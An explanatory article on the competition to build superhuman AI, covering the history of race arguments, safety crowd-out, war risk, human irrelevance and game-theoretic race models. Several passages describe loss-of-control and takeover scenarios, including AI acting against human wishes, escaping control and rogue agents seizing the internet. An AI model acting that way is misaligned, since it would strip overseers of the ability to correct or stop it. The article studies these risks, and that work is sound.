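# The race to build superhuman AI and the prospect of human irrelevance: is the competition itself a catastrophic risk?

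## What the race is, and the three dangers attributed to it

The AI race is a competition among companies and states to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly everything. Each competitor speeds up mainly to get there before the others. Critics say the race crowds out safety, makes war between great powers more likely, and could leave people, including the winners, alive but unneeded. Many who favour racing agree that the technology is dangerous but argue that losing would be worse.

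Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some writers, such as the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*, define it more strictly as a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from engineering to literature. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

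An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. It could quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers build the next generation of systems, which then help more. The loop could include chip design and production as well as software. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which take time however intelligent the AI is.

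In December 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of the loop. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, and many others expect it within a decade. As recently as 2023, 2,778 experts surveyed gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The best-known competitors are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with one another and with developers in China. The US and Chinese governments also have a stake in the result.

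### How the idea of a race took shape

The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first one would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Although his argument involves no rival, Good wrote in his opening line, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reprints, that human survival depends on building the machine early.

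Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added rivalry to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA symposium that if superhuman intelligence is possible, it will be built even if every government understands the threat and is deeply afraid of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so attractive that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and that human competition would favour the dangerous one. He offered little support for either claim, and did not ask whether governments could inspect one another's laboratories, which a ban would depend on.

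An early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" appears in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written around 1997. Gubrud used it for systems that could replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He wrote mostly about molecular manufacturing (machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves), but held that advanced AI would raise much the same problems without it. In his view, nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but an arms industry that ran itself could multiply a country's forces so quickly that its rivals would feel pressure to move first. He doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead, but thought the fear that a rival might do so would be enough to start the race.

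Carl Shulman took up the question Vinge had skipped. By then, some writers wanted regulation to slow AI research, and others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and an extended abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) names the main differences. First, a small lead in AI research could produce a massive military gap, because a state whose AI starts to accelerate research a few months early may be many technological generations ahead before other states reach that point. Second, developing AI is dangerous in itself, as well as using it. Third, nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised plants, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware.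 Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree. This claim is weaker than Vinge's but more useful, because it treats the race as a coordination problem that states might or might not solve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). On Bostrom's account, a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project does not exist. The Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not believed, wrongly, that Germany might be close. How far competitors put speed before safety depends on factors such as how close the race is, how many teams are competing, how much luck matters and how far the teams share the same aims. In a reply on *Superintelligence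 28*, a reading-group post on this part of the book, the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that firms in a capitalist economy run arms races all the time, and that AI was already in one. He also doubted that safety and capability are as separate as the simple model assumes. If customers reward careful companies, he argued, a selfish company may still invest a lot in safety.

Officials have since adopted the language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 statement by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

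### Arms race, commercial race and finishing line

People use the word "race" for three kinds of competition, and the kinds differ in what happens to whoever comes second.

In an arms race, states build up their forces in response to one another. The build-up has no finishing line and can last as long as the rivalry does. It is often driven by a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Second place can be tolerable. Shulman and Armstrong note that a state with slightly worse drones can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

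In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and investors, and the runner-up can still do well. Scott Alexander gives the example of electricity in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race and got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander argues that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity, whatever a country gains by winning the race, its rivals will soon have too.

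Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race as having a clear goal state, and for that reason they say "there is no GDP race". One country's economy can outgrow another's for decades without either of them winning anything. The only goal they find that could make AI competition a race is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all rivals. On this view the runner-up loses everything, so a competitor who believes it may accept risks that would be absurd in a contest for market share.

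The case for racing to such a line has four premises, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about decisive advantage. Without such an advantage, the losers could hold out together against the leader and might eventually catch up, so losing would be a familiar kind of setback.

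The three kinds of competition overlap in practice. A company can simultaneously sell its model to consumers, supply an army and believe it is a few years from the finishing line. Because fear of a rival is enough to create a race dynamic, competitors could take the risks of racing to a finishing line even if none exists.

### The three dangers

Critics argue that racing crowds out safety because the resources a developer uses for testing and precautions can't go toward getting ahead. Shulman and Armstrong describe this as a collective action problem, because an accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. Each competitor therefore bears only part of the risk it creates by rushing. In their example, more computing power lets AI systems work at superhuman speed or in very large numbers, which accelerates progress but makes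 detailed human supervision infeasible. They expect the actors who are most optimistic about the risks to be the most likely to take the lead. If each competitor then lowers its precautions because the others do, the result is a race to the bottom, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later modeled formally. Critics fear that such a race could end in loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them any longer.

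Rivalry could also lead to war, even if no AI system malfunctions. If governments believe that AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets it. Rendall and colleagues add less deliberate routes to war. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, two sides can each conclude that they would win. Scholars disagree about how strong these pressures would be. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period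 before AGI, when nobody is quite sure of anyone's position.

The third danger is that people become irrelevant. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI can undersell one that keeps them, and an army or ministry that waits for human decisions can lose to one that does not. Even if every system is "aligned", meaning that it acts as its users or designers intend, competition may lead people to hand over one task after another until they no longer steer the economy or the state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among the catastrophic risks of AI as "gradual aligned AGI takeover", and other writers call it gradual disempowerment.

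Rendall and colleagues also count three dangers in a race, but a different three: being overtaken by a rival, war and loss of control. Being overtaken harms only the loser, and it is also the argument for racing. Their list omits irrelevance, which needs separate treatment because it does not depend on a technical failure. Someone who expects engineers to solve the alignment problem has an answer to the fear of losing control, but does not yet have one to the fear of irrelevance.

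### Irrelevance, and the label "mutually assured irrelevance"

Irrelevance means that people survive, but those in power no longer need their work, consent or cooperation. This idea is about as old as the idea of a race. When Vinge listed how badly the future might go, he included, alongside extinction, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Gubrud argued that this would matter because people limit what states can do. They get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", while a fully automated war machine would go into action without delay or resistance. He also feared for "surplus" populations in undemocratic states.

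Unlike extinction, irrelevance would leave people alive. They may even be comfortable, if the machines produce plenty and somebody chooses to share it. But they would depend on that choice and have no bargaining power if it changed.

A takeover by hostile AI requires systems that pursue their own aims against human wishes, but people could become irrelevant by willingly adopting obedient systems, each time for a sensible reason.

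Domination by a human winner is the danger hardest to distinguish from human irrelevance, because the two can occur together. A dictator still needs people as soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, and that need has always given them some power over the dictator. They lose that power if they become irrelevant. Irrelevance can also occur without anyone dominating, if several powers all run on AI and treat their populations as a cost.

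"Mutually assured irrelevance" describes a race that leaves every competitor irrelevant, whoever finishes first. It is not an established term. A web search for the exact phrase finds only related ideas, chiefly "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this as a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance. Both phrases play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), nuclear deterrence that rests on each side's ability to destroy the other even after being struck first.

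No one has shown that human irrelevance is "assured." For the winners to become irrelevant too, competition must push them to hand over their decisions to AI, because rivals who decide faster would otherwise beat them. That pressure is easy to imagine in a long contest between near equals. It is less clear in a race that somebody wins outright, since a victor with no rivals left could keep people in charge without risking defeat, unless the handover had already gone too far to reverse.

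The comparison with MAD also fails because nuclear destruction deters by being sudden, unmistakable and inflicted by an enemy in response to an attack. Irrelevance would come slowly, from a competitor's own successes, and each step towards it would look like an advantage at the time. A government can understand this and still never reach a point at which the threat makes it stop.

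## The argument that racing crowds out safety

Before anyone can hand an economy or an army over to AI, somebody has to build the systems. The first charge against the race is that competition makes the builders careless. The argument has four premises:

1. Being first is worth a great deal.
2. Precautions cost time or capability.
3. Each actor expects its rivals to press on.
4. If a system fails catastrophically, the harm falls on everyone and not only on the actor that built it.

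The conclusion is that each actor takes more risk than all of them would choose together.

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point and the developer's chance of finishing first by ten. A self-interested developer will run the tests only if it cares more than ten times as much about avoiding the catastrophe as about winning. If all the competitors ran the tests, though, they would each lose three months, but nobody's chance of winning would change and the world would be safer. Each developer could therefore want everyone to test and still skip the tests itself.

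The fourth premise needs qualification. A factory owner can pollute a river and avoid the harm by living upstream, but no developer could avoid the harm from a superintelligence that escaped control. A developer who thought the danger was large would therefore have a selfish reason to be careful. The argument applies best to a developer who thinks the risk is small, or who thinks a rival will take it anyway.

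The strength of the first premise depends on whether the first developer to build AGI could dominate the others, and the third depends on what rivals are actually doing. The second concerns the work of making AI safe. If precautions took no time or resources, even a fierce race would give developers no reason to skip them.

### What precautions cost

Precautions take time. Developers can run some tests only once a system exists, and while they test it, the system neither earns money nor helps build its successor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win the race. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that developers may have to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be surer that they can trust their systems.

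Governments and the public also need time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list problems that better machine learning can't solve by itself, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, or reaching an agreement that removes the loser's reason to start a preventive war. Legislatures have to deliberate over such problems, and faster progress in AI doesn't speed up that process.

Safety work also takes up researchers and computing power. People who can do alignment research are scarce, and AI systems now do part of the work in both alignment and capabilities research, so a company has to divide machine labour as well as staff between them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to pull staff and machine labour towards capabilities and fending off rivals. Nobody knows how much labour the main technical problems in safety will take, so a developer that races is betting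 that a reduced amount will be enough. Aschenbrenner again accepts the trade-off, saying that safety may require a large fraction of computing power to go to alignment research instead of capabilities.

Racing also discourages openness. A developer that publishes its methods lets outsiders check them and other companies copy its precautions, but it also helps its rivals catch up. The problem is worst between rival states, which most need outside checks but also risk the most by allowing them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Within one country, a company can show a regulator its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and trust the regulator to keep its secrets. If the United States showed such a case to an international body with Chinese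 staff, it would naturally assume that its algorithms had leaked.

Some precautions are profitable, however, as Brundage noted. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. The second premise therefore applies only to unprofitable precautions.

Because safe products sell, we can expect AI companies to do some safety work even in a race, but we shouldn't count on it being enough. Customers will notice an agent that deletes their files, but they can't easily notice a small chance that a model still in the laboratory will get out of control. That chance also threatens people who never bought anything. Airlines and drug makers have strong commercial reasons to avoid killing their customers, yet governments still make them satisfy a regulator. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those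 for nuclear power or commercial flight, which he says is vastly more than the law now requires.

### A toy model of safe development

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how speed and safety interact using a simple model from Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). The model measures the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

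Three things help keep the frontier of AI capabilities within the range a developer can handle safely. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation tracks and forecasts where the frontier and the edge of the range are. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or steer when the frontier is about to leave the range. Carlsmith compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it. They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

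Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing lowers the value of existing safety research. This can happen even if no researchers leave safety work. Much of the research evaluates risk, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of progress, and audits that look for hidden objectives, and its warnings are of little use to a developer that can't stop. Methods for getting safe work out of a system that nobody fully trusts also depend on restraint in the end, because most researchers admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability.

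The other conclusion is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a developer in a race moves twice as fast at every point, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, and safety researchers have half as long to study it and work with it. If a developer normally spends a year at each of ten levels, researchers get ten years of study. At double speed they get five, and they reach every level less prepared than they would have been.

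Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this holds "all else being equal", which may not be the case. If AI systems do much of the safety research, getting better systems sooner will speed up that research too. *AI for AI safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour advances capabilities and one in which it advances safety. The outcome depends on which loop runs faster. That depends partly on where developers put the labour, and competition distorts that choice. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that even automated research needs people to make time for it.

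The model is crude, and Carlsmith lists several of its simplifications. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability, so the safety range has no sharp edge. A developer that could build a system safely may still choose an unsafe method, and because competition affects what developers choose, the gap between what they can do and what they actually do could matter as much as the range itself. There are also many developers, each with its own range and frontier, so one that stops in time doesn't stop the others. The model also leaves open how far the safety range extends. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, a developer could keep racing without ever leaving that range.

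### Whether safety research needs a fast frontier

People who favour racing answer the point about time by arguing that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons. Researchers need strong systems to study, because findings about weak ones may not carry over, and strong systems can also do research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful successors. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, and that a botched training run or a missed change of methods could ruin that work.

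The reply shows that safety researchers need good models, but not that they need those models to be replaced quickly. On this evidence, it would be best to build a stronger system and then keep using it for as long as researchers can still learn from it.

A narrower argument for racing works better. A company that falls behind loses access to frontier models, so its safety team has a stake in its position. But when one careful company overtakes another, access moves from one team to the other, and the total time anyone has with each generation of models stays the same or shrinks. The leading company could also let outside researchers use its models, which would help them without a race.

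### The cost of waiting

Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing. If it did, any delay in building it would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in 2026 that people now alive would benefit from a slowdown of at most a few years, even if everybody observed it. This can hold even if the first superintelligence would have a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the danger falls each year.

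Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at 0.1 percent. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, delaying it another year is worthwhile if the delay lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the upper figure to someone who counts only people now living. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which means a delay must reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile, but Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

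Carlsmith expects a delay to meet the threshold easily for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a guess about how fast alignment research would progress, which nobody has measured. Still, both calculations count against a very long pause much more than they support a race. A race may leave developers only months to spare, whereas even Bostrom's calculation allows for years. The calculations are also a problem for anyone who would halt AI over a very small risk, or until somebody can prove that it is safe, because waiting also leads to deaths.

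### A careless or authoritarian winner

Another defence of racing is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be somebody careful. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if a rival country does, and in the rival's case any survivors live under the rival's order. If the rival is certain to rush, the argument for rushing too is strong.

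Now suppose the risk would be only 10 percent if neither country rushed. Rushing against a rival who holds back adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a somewhat better world order if humanity survives may not be worth that. The defence therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and also on a country's belief that its own developers are safer than its rival's. Both sides can believe this, but at least one of them will be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race no matter what, but they deny that any opponent is certain to do so.

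Aschenbrenner is more worried about what an authoritarian winner would do with a system that works. Past dictatorships have all been vulnerable to coups and uprisings. He argues that a ruler with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police would have nothing to fear from either, so such a dictatorship could be permanent. If democracies regulate their developers and dictatorships don't, the democracies could lose some or all of their lead. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, thinks writers on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

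Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole comparison. Their 2025 book argues that nobody should build superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from its online supplement, argues that good intentions can't help a developer who doesn't know how to put them into a machine: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's engineers have almost no chance of doing this, the politics of whoever wins the race make no difference.

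That condition assumes great confidence about how hard alignment is, which remains open and bitterly disputed. Who wins matters more when the winner is more likely to be able to control what it builds. If that chance is around 50 percent, as in Carlsmith's example, a reasonable person could care about both the winner's politics and its caution, and would want a developer with decent aims to have enough time to be careful.

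### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner proposes to get that time through a large lead. He agrees that safety work slows developers down and concludes that only an actor who is well ahead has time for it. If American developers lead China by two months, he expects them to race through the intelligence explosion "no holds barred". If they lead by two years, they could "cash in" part of the lead by stopping for extra alignment work.

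He considers a treaty fanciful. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could put them at a permanent disadvantage, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect others to do the same. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. He proposes that the democracies first secure their lead, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepts safety rules.

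In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a version of this reasoning in an essay calling for a slowdown. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months, unless companies paced their work. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry a few days earlier, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's position within nine hours. But Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, treated democracies' lead over authoritarian states as the limit on how much time they can spend slowing down. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

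A lead may give researchers less time for safety work than it seems to, because racing to gain it brings AGI sooner. Suppose that AGI would take six years at an unhurried pace, and that a race cuts this to three and leaves the winner one year ahead. If the winner uses that year for safety work, researchers will have had four years instead of six. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that a year with nearly superhuman systems is worth several with weaker ones. That may be so, but the winner might not get a full year. Carlsmith warns that the lead might be small when everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain time for safety.

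A lead also shrinks while the leader pauses. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. The rival could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model, and Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were trivially easy for China to infiltrate.

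For that reason he wants the laboratories locked down, and this is the most persuasive part of his case. A state can gain a lead by hurrying or by holding others back. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for both in August 2026, in a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues, when he urged actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Better security and limits on a rival's chips can lengthen a lead without reducing the safety margin of the leader's own systems, although a rival who feels cornered may try harder. The crowding-out argument therefore applies mainly to a lead gained by hurrying.

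A lead of any length improves safety only if its holder is willing to slow down. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point to a conflict between the reasons for wanting a lead and the reasons for using it to slow down. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other states could keep up. In theory, fast growth is also when the danger of losing control is greatest. A pause is therefore most necessary when every month seems decisive, and a government that has raced for years on that belief would have to give up six months. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his series, adds that describing the contest this way helps create the danger it describes. Rivals who hear that America intends to dominate them have more reason to keep racing.

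The lead that Amodei would use to slow down belongs to American companies as a group. A company that slows down alone gives up its own lead over its American competitors, which may be far shorter than the national one. David Sacks, a former Trump official, overlooks this difference when he dares OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately without waiting for the government. He wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", and the dare is a fair test of sincerity. But to use the national lead, the companies would have to slow down together, which requires an agreement or a law. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about such laws within a single country, where a government already exists to enforce them.

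Finally, the leader has to know when to stop. Stopping too early wastes the lead on systems that were never dangerous, and stopping too late makes the lead worthless. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, so a leader could misjudge both how far ahead it is and how close its next system is to exceeding its control. Its own staff would be judging ambiguous test results while knowing what the company stood to lose from a delay. The September discussion partly concerned outside evaluators who would work inside the companies but would not share their interest in avoiding delay. Berkowitz noted, however, that the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what such oversight meant, or what "slow" meant.

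## Game-theoretic models of the race

A developer can want everyone to run safety tests and still skip its own, depending on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game-theoretic model lists the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good the result is for a given player.

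In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome need not be good for anyone. When everyone at a concert stands up, nobody sees better than if they had all stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, finds this structure in the popular argument that if we don't build AGI, somebody worse will.

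In a coordination game, each player wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both be equilibria. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", meaning that both sides prefer mutual restraint but holding back alone is dangerous. Each side will therefore keep an agreement as long as it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each has a reason to break the agreement even if it is sure the other will keep it.

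### How much safety a race leaves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and most later models build on it. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

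A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal and whoever skimps most on safety wins.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains ε*se*/μ. But if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

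*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if that fraction is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this gives *s* = 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.005, and would cost it the same 0.005 in added risk.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams can take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway. In equilibrium, *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If μ is small enough that no team reaches full safety, the probability of disaster, averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

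If every team knows every team's capability, the leader only has to stop the runner-up from overtaking. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, a runner-up whose capability is lower by Δ must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, *s* = Δ/*e*. With two teams and μ = 1, the capability gap averages one third, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) the leader's safety also averages one third.

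The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. When no team knows any capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals. More teams can instead lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

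Knowledge also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. With two teams at full enmity, a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race, while the strongest possible team still chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same as it would without that knowledge. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well makes no further difference in the first two rows of the table, and in the third it makes the race safer than private knowledge does. It does more harm when capability matters more. At μ = 3, with two teams and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 0 when teams know no one's capability, 0.15 when they know only their own, and 0.30 when they also know their rivals'.

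Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column because losing is less bad. The 0 in the table is a borderline case, however, since *s* has only just reached 1. At *e* = 0.6 the risk would be 0.17.

These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Teams can't leave the race or make agreements, and only the winner's AI is dangerous. The most important assumption is that a team at full enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. If a disaster counts as −1 instead of 0, the same calculation for two ignorant teams at *e* = 1 gives full safety instead of 0.5. So the model shows how competition could lead people to take terrible risks, but only if they fear losing about as much as they fear a disaster.

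### When knowing the rival's position helps

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. The advantage from a higher score grows with the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 99 percent at *m* = 50.

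More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to gamble on safety, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners. In one worked example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness, *m*, reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Emery-Xu and his co-authors associate low decisiveness with the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with the final stage of development.

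They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This seems closer to AI, where a laboratory in second place may be running a system almost as powerful as the leader's.

The article illustrates its results with historical examples. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented the race by giving credible information about their capabilities. The example fits, but it is one of four they chose to match four predictions. Their model also describes the invention of a new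 weapon, whereas this race was as much about the number of missiles.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model, also focuses on the state that is behind. It concludes that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A large lead may therefore calm a race between moderate rivals, but according to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, in the same model a large gap increases the danger between bitter enemies.

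### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries could both hold back. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

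If a country's rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is less than 2, both countries accelerate, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 2, neither country wants to accelerate first, so this is a coordination game.

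If the rival is already accelerating, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating still leaves it 2 better off. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium in this model, however large the danger. That result depends on assuming that a country suffers the full harm even if it stays careful and still builds AGI first. A careful winner might prevent much of that harm.

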